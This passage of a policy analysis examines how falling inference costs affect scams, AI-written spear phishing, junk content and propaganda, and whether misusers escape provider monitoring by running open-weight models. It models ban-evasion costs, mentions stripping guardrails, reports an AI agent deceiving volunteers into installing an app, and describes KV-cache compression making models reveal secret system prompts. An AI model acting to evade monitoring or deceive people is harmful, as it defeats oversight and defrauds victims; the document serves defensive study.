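Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, worked out what this rule implies for a scammer choosing whom to pursue. He writes it as:

*d > C ÷ (G + C)*

Here *d* is the share of people who would pay, *C* is the cost of an attempt, and *G* is the net gain from a success. Since *G + C* is the victim's payment, this is the same rule as before. If 1 percent of people would pay, pursuing everyone makes sense only when the net gain is at least 99 times the cost.

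In the "Nigerian" scam, a stranger offers a share of a fortune and later asks the victim to send money. The first email costs almost nothing to send, but a person has to write back to anyone who answers, sometimes many times. That labour is wasted on people who realise it is a scam before paying. Herley argues that scammers send implausible emails to avoid this waste, because sceptical people delete them and those who answer are unusually likely to pay. In one online collection of these emails, 51 percent named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34 percent named Ivory Coast or another West African country.

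Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Inexperienced scammers may copy an easy, familiar format that rarely works. That is a fair criticism of his explanation, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on why scammers word their emails this way.

In Herley's model, the scammer scores people by how likely they seem to pay, starts with the best prospects, and stops when the next group would cost more than it brings in. That point comes where:

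*added share of victims ÷ added share of non-victims = ((1 − d) ÷ d) × (C ÷ G)*

Cost and rarity appear in the same expression, so a tenfold fall in cost roughly makes up for victims being ten times rarer.

The next table applies the model to invented inputs. Of a million people, 1,000 would eventually pay the scammer $500. Given one of these future victims and one other person, the scammer picks the victim nine times in ten.

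| Cost per conversation | Victims | Conversations that earn nothing | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 320 | 11,000 | $90,000 |
| $0.60 | 790 | 157,000 | $300,000 |
| $0.06 | 980 | 604,000 | $450,000 |

The first tenfold cut in cost raises the number of victims about 2.5-fold. The second raises it by only a quarter, because the scammer has already found most of the people who would pay. The number of wasted conversations grows much faster than the number of victims. A scammer who can talk to everyone almost for free also has less reason to deter sceptics, so the first message should become more believable.

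### Inside the scam compounds

Romance-baiting scams depend on weeks or months of conversation. The scammer befriends or courts a stranger, then steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, using trafficked workers whom they punish for missing quotas. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly trafficking survivors, and 30 held more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist.

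In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 percent of the staff found targets and won their trust, mostly by following scripts, then handed them to senior staff. The other 13 percent extracted the money, managed the operation, laundered the proceeds and ran the technology.

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on reported using ChatGPT daily. Workers used it to polish drafts, translate messages, and write replies based on the chat so far. Fewer than 35 percent described trials of automation, such as one worker using a model to answer several targets at once. Nobody described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage.

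Insiders said cost was the main barrier, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for a model through an API (a service that gives software access to the model and charges per token). This is unusually direct evidence that the price of inference deters some misusers, and it concerns long conversations, where price matters most.

The comparison may have changed since. Suppose a compound spends $10 a day to hold and feed a worker who sends 300 replies (both figures are invented). At that rate, 200 replies from the worker would cost $6.67, compared with 62 cents for Claude Haiku 5.5 and $49 for Claude Fable 5.2 when the model rereads the whole conversation at full price. A cheap model would cost less than the worker, but a top model would do so only with caching or notes. The compound would still need someone to build and supervise the system.

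To test whether a model could win people's trust, Gressel and colleagues had 22 volunteers text two partners for seven days. The volunteers believed both were human, but one was an AI agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46 percent (about ten people) and the human 18 percent (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the AI more, and they sent it most of their messages.

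The result is striking but tentative. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled left before the end. The two partners recommended different apps, a puzzle game and a productivity tool, so part of the gap could reflect which app people wanted. The human partners had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal work, whereas a worker in a scam compound may have months of practice and face violence for failing. Volunteers also had to chat for at least 15 minutes a day. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

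The agent did not need a long context. It started each day with daily summaries and the last 20 messages, then added new messages as they arrived. It sometimes forgot a volunteer's name or introduced itself twice, but people accepted an apology. A forgetful persona may therefore arouse less suspicion than its errors on memory tests would suggest, so there is less reason to pay for rereading the whole conversation.

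The interviews also fit Herley's account of how scammers choose targets. Operators drop people who have little money, answer rarely or keep expressing doubts. They would have less reason to do so if replies cost almost nothing, so labour probably still limited them in 2025.

A partly automated scam that OpenAI described in February 2026 comes closer to what Herley's model predicts. The network behind it, probably based in Cambodia, advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted everyone who followed the link, then sent them to Telegram, where staff using ChatGPT worked alongside automated replies. A "mentor" there pressed them to pay for a series of invented tasks. It cost almost nothing for the chatbot to talk to unlikely victims, but the operation still had separate teams for finding targets, receiving them and supervising the work.

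Judging by their own messages, the scammers dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure. If they had 300 targets, each exchanging 40 messages a day with them for five days, rereading every conversation in full would cost about $37 a day with Haiku 5.5 and nearly $3,000 a day with GPT-6.2 Astra. Using Astra could wipe out their profit. Haiku already costs so little that making it free would barely increase their profit.

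Anthropic's September 2026 report also describes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud users. Fake platforms were already cheap without AI. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of an investment site, with its source code, cost a little over $200.

### What a phishing email earns

Phishing needs much less conversation. The sender tries to get someone to click a harmful link or reveal a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to one person. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) tested four kinds of email on 101 university volunteers who thought they had signed up for a study of targeted marketing. Of those who received ordinary spam, 12 percent clicked the link, compared with 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails that an AI system researched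 and wrote by itself, and 56 percent when a person could correct the AI's work.

The automated system cost about 4 cents per email. Two of the researchers took about 34 minutes per target to do the same work by hand. The models had also improved. In 2024, 71 percent of the AI-written emails needed no changes, up from 25 percent in the team's 2023 work.

Heiding and colleagues then estimated the profit. They assumed that a victim loses $136 and that 2.35 percent of clicks lead to a payment, a rate they borrowed from legitimate online marketing because no good figure for phishing exists. The expected takings from an AI-written email are:

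*0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72*

They set this against costs of 4 cents for the model, 1 cent for sending the email and a minute of a person's time. At the global average wage of $2.25 an hour, the automated system earned a profit of $98 an hour and the human experts earned $1.20. An earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), estimated that automation increased profit by up to 50 times for larger audiences.

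Most of this advantage comes from labour. Free inference would raise the automated system's profit from $98 to about $100 an hour. In the one scenario where the system lost money, with US wages and few clicks leading to payment, free inference would cut the loss from $11.20 an hour to $8.80.

The comparison with human experts also favours AI less than it appears to. The profit calculation counts 30 minutes of expert time for every email, but in the experiment the experts wrote a single email that suited all 24 people in their group. Spreading that half hour over 24 recipients would give a profit of about $80 an hour, not far below the AI system's $98. Heiding and colleagues reasonably reply that one email would not suit a large and varied audience, so AI's advantage should grow with the number of targets.

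Start-up cost matters more to a new phisher than the price of tokens. Heiding and colleagues estimate that building their phishing system took 260 hours, worth $16,120. At the same wage and payment rate, a phisher would have to email 9,878 people to recover that cost. Free tokens would lower the number to about 9,640, while halving the development time would lower it to about 4,940. A model that writes software well would help a new phisher far more than a cheaper model.

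### A test on people at work

Volunteers may click more readily than people dealing with their ordinary email. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) tested 7,741 people as part of a university's security training. The researchers used open-weight models on one graphics chip to look people up and write to them. Generating 4,010 personalized emails cost about $120, or 3 cents each, while a person needed nearly 12 hours to write 100.

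Personalized AI emails got clicks from 10.0 percent of recipients, compared with about 4 percent for generic emails and 54 percent in the volunteer study. Emails that people personalized by hand got clicks from 24.2 percent, although that group had only 99 recipients.

The table combines these click rates with Heiding and colleagues' estimates of takings, wages and sending costs. It leaves out the costs of setting up the system and turning a click into money. Amounts are in US cents per email.

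| Email | Click rate | Cost | Expected takings | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% | 1 | 13 | 12 |
| Personalized by AI | 10.0% | 4 | 32 | 28 |
| Personalized by a person | 24.2% | 28 | 77 | 49 |

When labour costs $2.25 an hour, emails written by a person still earn the most per target, which may help explain why groups with very cheap labour keep using it. But one person writes only about eight of these emails an hour, so at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour, each email would cost more than $4 and lose money.

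Personalizing an email with AI costs 3 cents more than sending a generic one and brings in an extra 19 cents. Personalizing would lose money if inference cost ten times as much, but cutting the cost to a tenth would raise profit by less than 3 cents. Once a fall in price has made a method worthwhile, further falls may have little effect. On these assumptions, mass personalized phishing is already worthwhile, and cheaper inference would add little to its profit.

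Czybik and colleagues also found that more information about the target did not help. The click rate was 12.7 percent among people with little public information and 12.1 percent among those with a moderate amount. People with the most public information were significantly less likely to click. Given more material, the models tended to write vaguer emails with fewer specific facts. The people with the most public information may also have been warier. Either way, a longer context would not obviously have raised the click rate. A better model might have, since ChatGPT produced better profiles in a small trial.

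For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers in California, and 12 people clicked. Such emails can therefore deceive older people, but the study had no human-written emails for comparison, so we can't tell from it whether AI makes phishing more effective.

### Losses and the trend before ChatGPT

According to FBI figures that Heiding and Lermen cite, more than 147,000 Americans aged 60 and over lost nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, or about $33,000 each. If a scammer took that much from every victim, a $49 conversation with a top model would break even at a success rate of 0.15 percent. If the scammer took $136 per victim, the figure Heiding and colleagues use, the break-even rate would be 36 percent. The price of long conversations therefore matters most for small frauds, because scammers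 who target people's life savings can already afford the best models.

These losses cover all online fraud, whether or not the criminals used AI. Victims often can't tell if AI was involved, so official statistics can't easily separate AI-assisted fraud from the rest. The timing also suggests other causes. Phishing reports to the FBI rose from about 115,000 in 2019 to 300,000 in 2023, but ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. Reports of impersonation scams with high losses among older Americans more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, a period that also began well before cheap AI. Language models may have added to these increases later, but the totals don't show by how much.

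### Junk content

Some people publish junk articles for advertising money, with little concern for accuracy or usefulness. At a hypothetical rate of $2 per 1,000 views, a publisher earns 0.2 cents per view. The table shows how many views an article needs to cover the cost of its text, assuming 5,000 tokens per rewritten article and a hypothetical fee of $10 for a human writer.

| Writer | Cost per article | Views needed |
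|---|---|---|
| Freelance writer | $10 | 5,000 |
| GPT-4 at its launch price | 19 cents | 94 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.15 cents | 1 |

Replacing the human writer saves the most money, but the fall in model prices since 2023 matters too. An article on a subject that only 20 people look up would have lost money at GPT-4's launch price, but makes a small profit with Haiku 5.5. Junk publishers should therefore have responded to falling prices more than most other people who misuse AI, especially as they can skip human review. Another price cut would do little, because an article needs at least one view to earn anything, and the publisher still has to pay for hosting and get the page into search results.

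Copying costs even less than rewriting, as the fake political news sites showed, so a count of AI-written articles can rise without any increase in junk. Such counts also depend on software that guesses whether a model wrote a text. If it catches a share *s* of AI-written articles and wrongly flags a share *f* of human-written ones, the true share is:

*true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)*

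For example, suppose a detector catches 95 percent of AI-written articles and wrongly flags 5 percent of human-written ones. If 10 percent of a sample is AI-written, the detector would flag 14 percent of it. If the detector flagged 5 percent, the sample could contain no AI-written articles at all. Running the detector on articles published before ChatGPT gives an estimate of its false-positive rate, though writing styles may have changed since then.

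### Cost, language or quality?

The clearest change in everyday fraud is that scammers can now work in languages they don't speak well. The insiders in Gressel and colleagues' study routinely used ChatGPT to reach victims in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian. In another case from Cambodia, OpenAI found scammers who posed as American lawyers and offered to recover money people had lost in earlier frauds. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their targets. The dating scam's staff also used it to translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers.

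Better models explain much of the rest, including the rise in phishing emails that needed no correction. Anthropic reports that individual criminals have sustained attacks on many victims that, a year earlier, would have required several skilled operators. Scam compounds also considered more than price when choosing models. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that managers forbade Chinese models for fear of government surveillance.

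Some criminals use AI at someone else's expense, so lower prices would not save them money. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing companies' data and demanding payment, also stole AI access keys from their victims and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

The price of inference has therefore mattered mainly where a model replaces labour that was too expensive or competes with labour that is extremely cheap. Cheaper inference helped make mass personalized phishing profitable and may now do the same for automated romance scams, though romance scams still use human labour. Gressel and colleagues identified more than 500 suspected scam compounds in Cambodia, Myanmar, Laos and the Philippines, and thousands of trafficking victims remained trapped in them.

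Criminals also still need people to collect the money. Herley pointed out in 2012 that criminals could steal passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they had to recruit and manage "mules" to move the money. In the compounds, senior staff handle the final extraction because a mistake could waste weeks of work. In the 300-person division, a model that did all the early conversation would replace about 260 workers and leave about 40 to do everything else.

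The quotas suggest that those 40 senior staff had time for more victims, since managers would be unlikely to punish workers for finding too few if the senior staff were already too busy. Cheaper conversations would then lead to more victims, until the people who extract and launder the money could not keep up. If the senior staff had no time for more, automation would save the syndicate money but not lead to more victims.

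## Does cheaper inference help misusers avoid monitoring, and do defenders gain too?

Someone who runs an open-weight model at home has no provider to refuse their requests, watch for abuse or ban them. Cheaper inference could therefore help a misuser even if it saves them no money, by letting them run a capable model on hardware they own.

The parameters of a 32-billion-parameter model take up 64 GB at 2 bytes each, too much for a gaming card. At half a byte each, they take up 16 GB, which leaves about 14 GB for the KV cache on a 32 GB card. If the model has 64 layers, and the same 8 key-value heads and head dimension of 128 as in the earlier examples, the cache can hold about 53,000 tokens. A 60,000-token conversation would not fit, but three would fit with fourfold cache compression.

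In data up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing less than $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks.

### How abilities spread

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why such a lag exists at all. They treat a model's performance as a function of what its developer spends on training:

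*performance = f(investment)*

Improvements in chips and algorithms have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model. The biggest spenders therefore stay ahead as everyone else reaches their earlier levels, and the biggest spenders are usually the first to discover dangerous abilities. Pilz and his co-authors adapted both effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

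Their model is about training, but someone who downloads a finished model pays only to run it. More efficient inference should therefore have the same two effects for downloaded models. People can run the same model on a cheaper GPU, or a better model on the GPU they already have.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when a task has a performance ceiling. Pilz and colleagues cite handwritten digit recognition, where accuracy passed 99 percent in the early 2000s and further progress hardly matters. Short political comments may have a similar ceiling, since few readers would notice whether one was adequate or excellent. Performance at running a whole campaign without supervision does not seem to have reached a ceiling yet, so the gap between open and closed models still matters for that task.

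Epoch AI put that gap at an average of 4 months between January and May 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. Its *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of 6 to 7 months in hacking ability as of October. *How far behind are open models* finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure is probably closer to the truth, because developers can't train on questions they haven't seen.

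Claude Mythos 5.1 came close to the maximum score on Anthropic's simulated influence campaigns in September 2026. If open models follow 4 to 10 months behind, anyone could download a model of similar ability between January and July 2027. This is a rough guess, because none of the estimates of that lag measures the ability to run an influence campaign. The best open models are also too large to run on a gaming graphics card.

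### Ten old chips

Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, estimated how much hardware a misuser would need. Puri, a researcher at RAND, simulated four campaigns based on real cases:

- a network of fake accounts posting about Brexit
- a phishing attack on a company with about 1,000 employees
- phone fraud with a cloned voice
- the production of about 100,000 fake nude images

Puri measured the computation and memory speed that each kind of output needs on a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip. Puri then ran simulations that varied model size, text length and the time available, with all models under 30 billion parameters. The upper estimates were raised tenfold to allow for extra work such as researching targets. Even then, ten V100s, which cost "mere thousands of dollars" on eBay, would be enough for any of the four campaigns.

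The study shows that hardware would not stop these campaigns but leaves open whether they would work. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models of this size are good enough. The simulated Brexit campaign matches a real one in number of posts, but that number does not indicate how many people would read them. The study does not involve long contexts either, because Puri measured text generation with prompts of only 150 tokens. Shrinking the models matters far more for these campaigns. Among more than 5,000 open models, the size needed to reach a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year.

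The original Brexit network posted about 65,000 tweets. Generating that many with GPT-6 Luna, from prompts as short as Puri's, would cost about $3. Saving $3 wouldn't justify buying ten chips, so the main reason to own them would be to avoid a provider's refusals and monitoring.

### What a ban costs

Musser works out how much that monitoring is worth avoiding. In his model, every draft carries a chance *λ* that the provider detects the misuse and bans the account, and every ban costs the operator an amount *P* to get round. Adding this to his earlier formula, a usable post costs:

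*(w ÷ (α × L) + IC + P × λ) ÷ p*

He assumes that a ban takes up between half an hour and two hours of a worker's time, which costs $6.84 on average. The table applies this cost to the earlier example, in which review costs 7.3 cents per draft, inference costs 1 cent and 75 percent of drafts are usable. A human-written post costs 44 cents.

| Chance of a ban per draft | Average drafts before a ban | Cost per usable post |
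|---|---|---|
| None | No bans | 11 cents |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 12 cents |
| 1% | 100 | 20 cents |
| 10% | 10 | $1.02 |

Musser finds that, under almost all his assumptions, a detection rate below 0.1 percent barely matters, a rate between 0.1 and 1 percent imposes real costs, and a rate of 10 percent removes the incentive to use the model because hiring writers is cheaper. If 75 percent of a model's drafts are usable, completely deterring a propagandist requires an average detection rate of 4 percent.

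All this assumes that the only alternative is to hire writers. If an open-weight model is available, the propagandist will switch to it once bans cost more than the extra bad drafts it produces. Musser calculates that if both models produce usable drafts more than half the time and the open one does 90 percent as well, monitoring can add less than $250,000 to the cost of a campaign of 10 million posts, or under 2.5 cents a post. The propagandist switches at a detection rate of about 0.2 percent, so raising the rate further doesn't add to their costs.

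Elsewhere Musser gives a figure of $740,000 for a monitored model with 75 percent usable drafts and an open one with 70 percent. This is hard to reconcile with the lower figure, since monitoring should cost the propagandist less when the open model is closer in quality to the monitored one. With the values in the table, his formula gives about $80,000 for the 75 and 70 percent models and $120,000 for an open model that does 90 percent as well as the monitored one, so the lower figure looks more reliable.

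Musser assumes the same inference cost for both models, which hides the effect of cheaper local inference. Suppose a draft costs 0.24 cents to generate with a rented model and 2.4 cents on the propagandist's own machines, using an open model that performs 90 percent as well. The propagandist would switch to the open model only if bans came more often than about once every 210 drafts. If local inference fell to 0.1 cents per draft, they would switch if bans came more often than once every 1,000 drafts. The most that monitoring could add to the cost of a post would fall from 4.3 cents to 0.9 cents. Saving about 2 cents per draft barely changes the budget of a campaign that reviews everything, but in this example it removes most of the cost the provider can impose.

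Operators who skip review have even more reason to leave monitored services. A draft from GPT-6 Luna costs 0.012 cents with a 1,000-token prompt. If a person still has to deal with each ban, a detection rate of 0.1 percent adds 0.68 cents per draft, more than 50 times the cost of inference. Even weak monitoring could therefore make a cheap automated campaign much more expensive, unless its software can replace banned accounts without human help.

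### Who stays and who leaves

Many state-linked operators have stayed with monitored models anyway, including those in the threat reports that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026.

Musser's model suggests one reason operators might stay with monitored models. Suppose adapting an open-weight model costs $600, the adapted model works as well as the monitored one, and the monitored model's provider detects 0.1 percent of drafts. Switching then saves money only after about 130,000 posts (95 percent interval 38,000 to 420,000). Most of the operations that AI companies have described produced fewer posts than that. Operators may also stay with a familiar tool because it is convenient.

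The AI companies' reports miss any operators who stopped using their services, but the security company Recorded Future found one by studying websites. Its report *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) describes CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516, which set up more than 300 websites in the first nine months of 2025. The network probably writes its articles with two "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open-weight model from Meta, on its own servers. Russian military intelligence reportedly helped pay for the servers.

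This case confirms that the indirect route is real, but it did not depend on the latest efficiency research. Llama 3 8B came out in April 2024, and rewriting a news article needs only a short context. Recorded Future calls the network's changes in technique, including the move to its own models, "only marginal improvements". The network already had sympathetic influencers to spread its stories. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had published its original stories or appeared on social media.

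### Instructions that disappear

Cache compression can also weaken safeguards on models that a company does control. Companies often put rules for a chatbot in a system prompt, which contains instructions that the model reads before each conversation. The same prompt serves many users, so its cache is an obvious candidate for compression.

Chen, Geh and colleagues (2025), in *The Pitfalls of KV Cache Compression*, tested five eviction methods on two open-weight models. Under compression, models given several instructions kept following some and ignored others. In the main experiment, the system prompt contained a task and a rule against revealing the prompt. As the researchers compressed the prompt further, the models mostly kept doing the task but began to reveal their instructions when asked. Some methods had deleted much more of the rule than of the task. Swapping the order of the two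 changed which one was affected more.

A provider could therefore save memory, see no change in ordinary answers, and not notice that a safety rule had stopped working. The experiment tested secrecy, not refusals of harmful requests. Refusal training should survive cache compression better than a written rule because it changes the model's parameters, which compression doesn't alter, but providers would need to check. People who run their own models write the system prompt themselves, so they lose no safeguard this way, though they may lose some of their own instructions, such as the details of a persona.

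Chen, Geh and colleagues propose either evicting entries evenly across instructions or protecting chosen words from eviction. Both methods reduced the leaks with little loss in task performance.

### What defenders can afford to read

Platforms and security teams also benefit from the 5- to 10-fold yearly fall in prices that Gundlach and colleagues report. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that security teams can adapt open-weight models and run them on their own infrastructure. This suits organisations that can't send their private email to an outside company.

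Screening that email is cheap. One of Puri's examples of ordinary AI use is a company where 1,000 employees each receive 100 emails a day, averaging 100 tokens per email. (Puri gives the total as 800,000 tokens, but the numbers multiply to 10 million.) The input alone would cost about $1 a day with GPT-6 Luna and $80 with Claude Fable 5.2.

On a social media platform, most of the cost of detecting fake posts comes from having moderators check what the model flags. Suppose 1,000 of every million posts are fake, and a model catches 800 of them. It reads a cached 1,000-token list of rules with each 40-token post and writes a 10-token verdict. A moderator then spends a minute on each flagged post, at the average US wage of $34.55 an hour. The table assumes that Luna wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine posts and Fable 0.1 percent. These error rates are invented. The table gives costs in US dollars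 per million posts.

| Model | Genuine posts flagged | Inference | Moderators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 9,990 | 19 | 6,210 | 6,230 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 999 | 920 | 1,040 | 1,960 |

Labour makes up most of the platform's costs with Luna, as it does for a propagandist who reviews every draft. Free inference would save the platform only $19, but a more accurate model would save thousands. Cheaper inference therefore helps defenders most by letting them use a good model on every post. If a model as good as Fable is now were available at a fifth to a tenth of the price, the $920 would fall to between $92 and $184.

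Long contexts help defenders look at whole accounts. An account that posts 20 times a day for a month produces about 24,000 tokens, which cost 0.24 cents to read with Luna. A platform could read a month of posts from a million accounts for $2,400 and look for personas that share phrases, opinions and schedules. Recorded Future (2024) reports that its analysts used generative AI extensively to study CopyCop's content and extract its main stories.

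Fact-checkers gain less from cheaper inference. Having a model read ten web pages of 2,500 tokens each and write a 1,000-token report costs about 0.3 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5 and 24 cents with Fable. But someone still has to verify the report, and the correction has to reach people who saw the original claim. Propagandists also struggle to get people's attention, and cheaper text doesn't solve that problem for either group.

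### Does a defender have to catch everything?

People often say that attackers need to succeed only once, while defenders have to stop every attempt. For propaganda, something closer to the opposite can be true. An account that posts 600 times in a month gives the platform 600 chances to catch it. Suppose the platform reads one post in a hundred and recognises half the fakes it reads. The chance of catching any particular post is 0.5 percent, but the chance of catching the account at least once is:

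*1 − 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 95 percent*

This assumes that each post gives the detector an independent chance to catch the persona, which is too optimistic because a detector fooled by one of the persona's posts may be fooled by the rest. False alarms also add up. If the model wrongly flags 1 percent of the genuine posts it reads, it will flag about 6 percent of real users who post as often as the persona. The platform would therefore need several warning signs before it removed anyone.

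Phishing is closer to the popular picture, because a single successful email can let a thief into a company. But defenders can make mass phishing unprofitable without stopping all of it. In the earlier example, a personalised AI email cost 4 cents and brought in 32 cents on average, so a filter that blocked seven in eight of these emails would eliminate the profit. If inference became ten times cheaper, the email would cost 1.3 cents and the filter would have to block 96 percent to do the same. The fall in price adds less than 3 cents to the phisher's profit per email, but the defender can let through only a third as many emails if phishing is to stay unprofitable.

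Speed matters too. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that the model GLM 5.3 turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, for about $1,000 each. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents automatically rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it. In Musser's terms, automation had lowered *P*, the cost of getting caught. If propagandists could also automate their recovery from bans, detecting them more often would achieve much less than his model predicts.

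### Which responses still work?

Refusal training makes a hosted model less useful to propagandists, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the openness that lets poorer countries adapt a model also lets anyone remove its guardrails. Misusers can also escape monitoring by switching to an open model. Both measures therefore work best against people who lack the skill or patience to switch, and the published cases suggest that many such people remain. A provider that can't improve its detection could make it harder to come back after a ban. In Musser's formula, a tenfold increase in the cost of a ban has the same effect as a tenfold increase in the detection rate, though stricter identity checks would also burden honest customers. As with detection, this stops helping once the propagandist prefers an open model.

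Restricting access to chips looks less promising. Puri finds that ordinary work, such as predicting the structures of 559 proteins, takes more computation than any of the simulated campaigns. A limit low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also block this work.

Watermarks are hidden signals that could help platforms recognise AI-generated text. But Musser notes that users can easily remove existing watermarks from open-weight models, and in 2023 it was unclear whether anyone could build one that survived retraining.

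A major advantage of measures on the platforms themselves is that they work whatever model wrote the text. In the earlier campaign, where each of a thousand accounts lasts a day, replacing them for a month costs $3,000 at X's average verification price but would cost about $148,000 at Japan's. No fall in the price of inference could offset that increase, because the campaign's text costs only $72 with Luna. But stricter verification also harms people such as those who can't show identity documents or who criticise their governments anonymously. Platforms could instead concentrate on accounts with large followings, which are much harder to replace than new ones. For fraud, the equivalent would be to concentrate on the banks and money mules that criminals use to collect payments.

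Pilz and colleagues recommend that large developers use the time before an ability spreads to test their models for dangerous abilities, share what they find with governments, and help build defences. Open models are 4 to 10 months behind, so developers have less than a year to do this. Releasing a model's parameters permanently ends the delay, so a developer has to test the model before releasing them.

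Researchers who make inference cheaper have fewer options for limiting misuse. Withholding a single method would only delay misusers, and it would also deny defenders the savings. Researchers could do more by checking whether their compressed models still follow safety instructions. For example, a platform's moderation model reads the same list of rules millions of times, so the platform has good reason to compress that list. If the method deletes the rule against impersonation, the model will let impersonators through.
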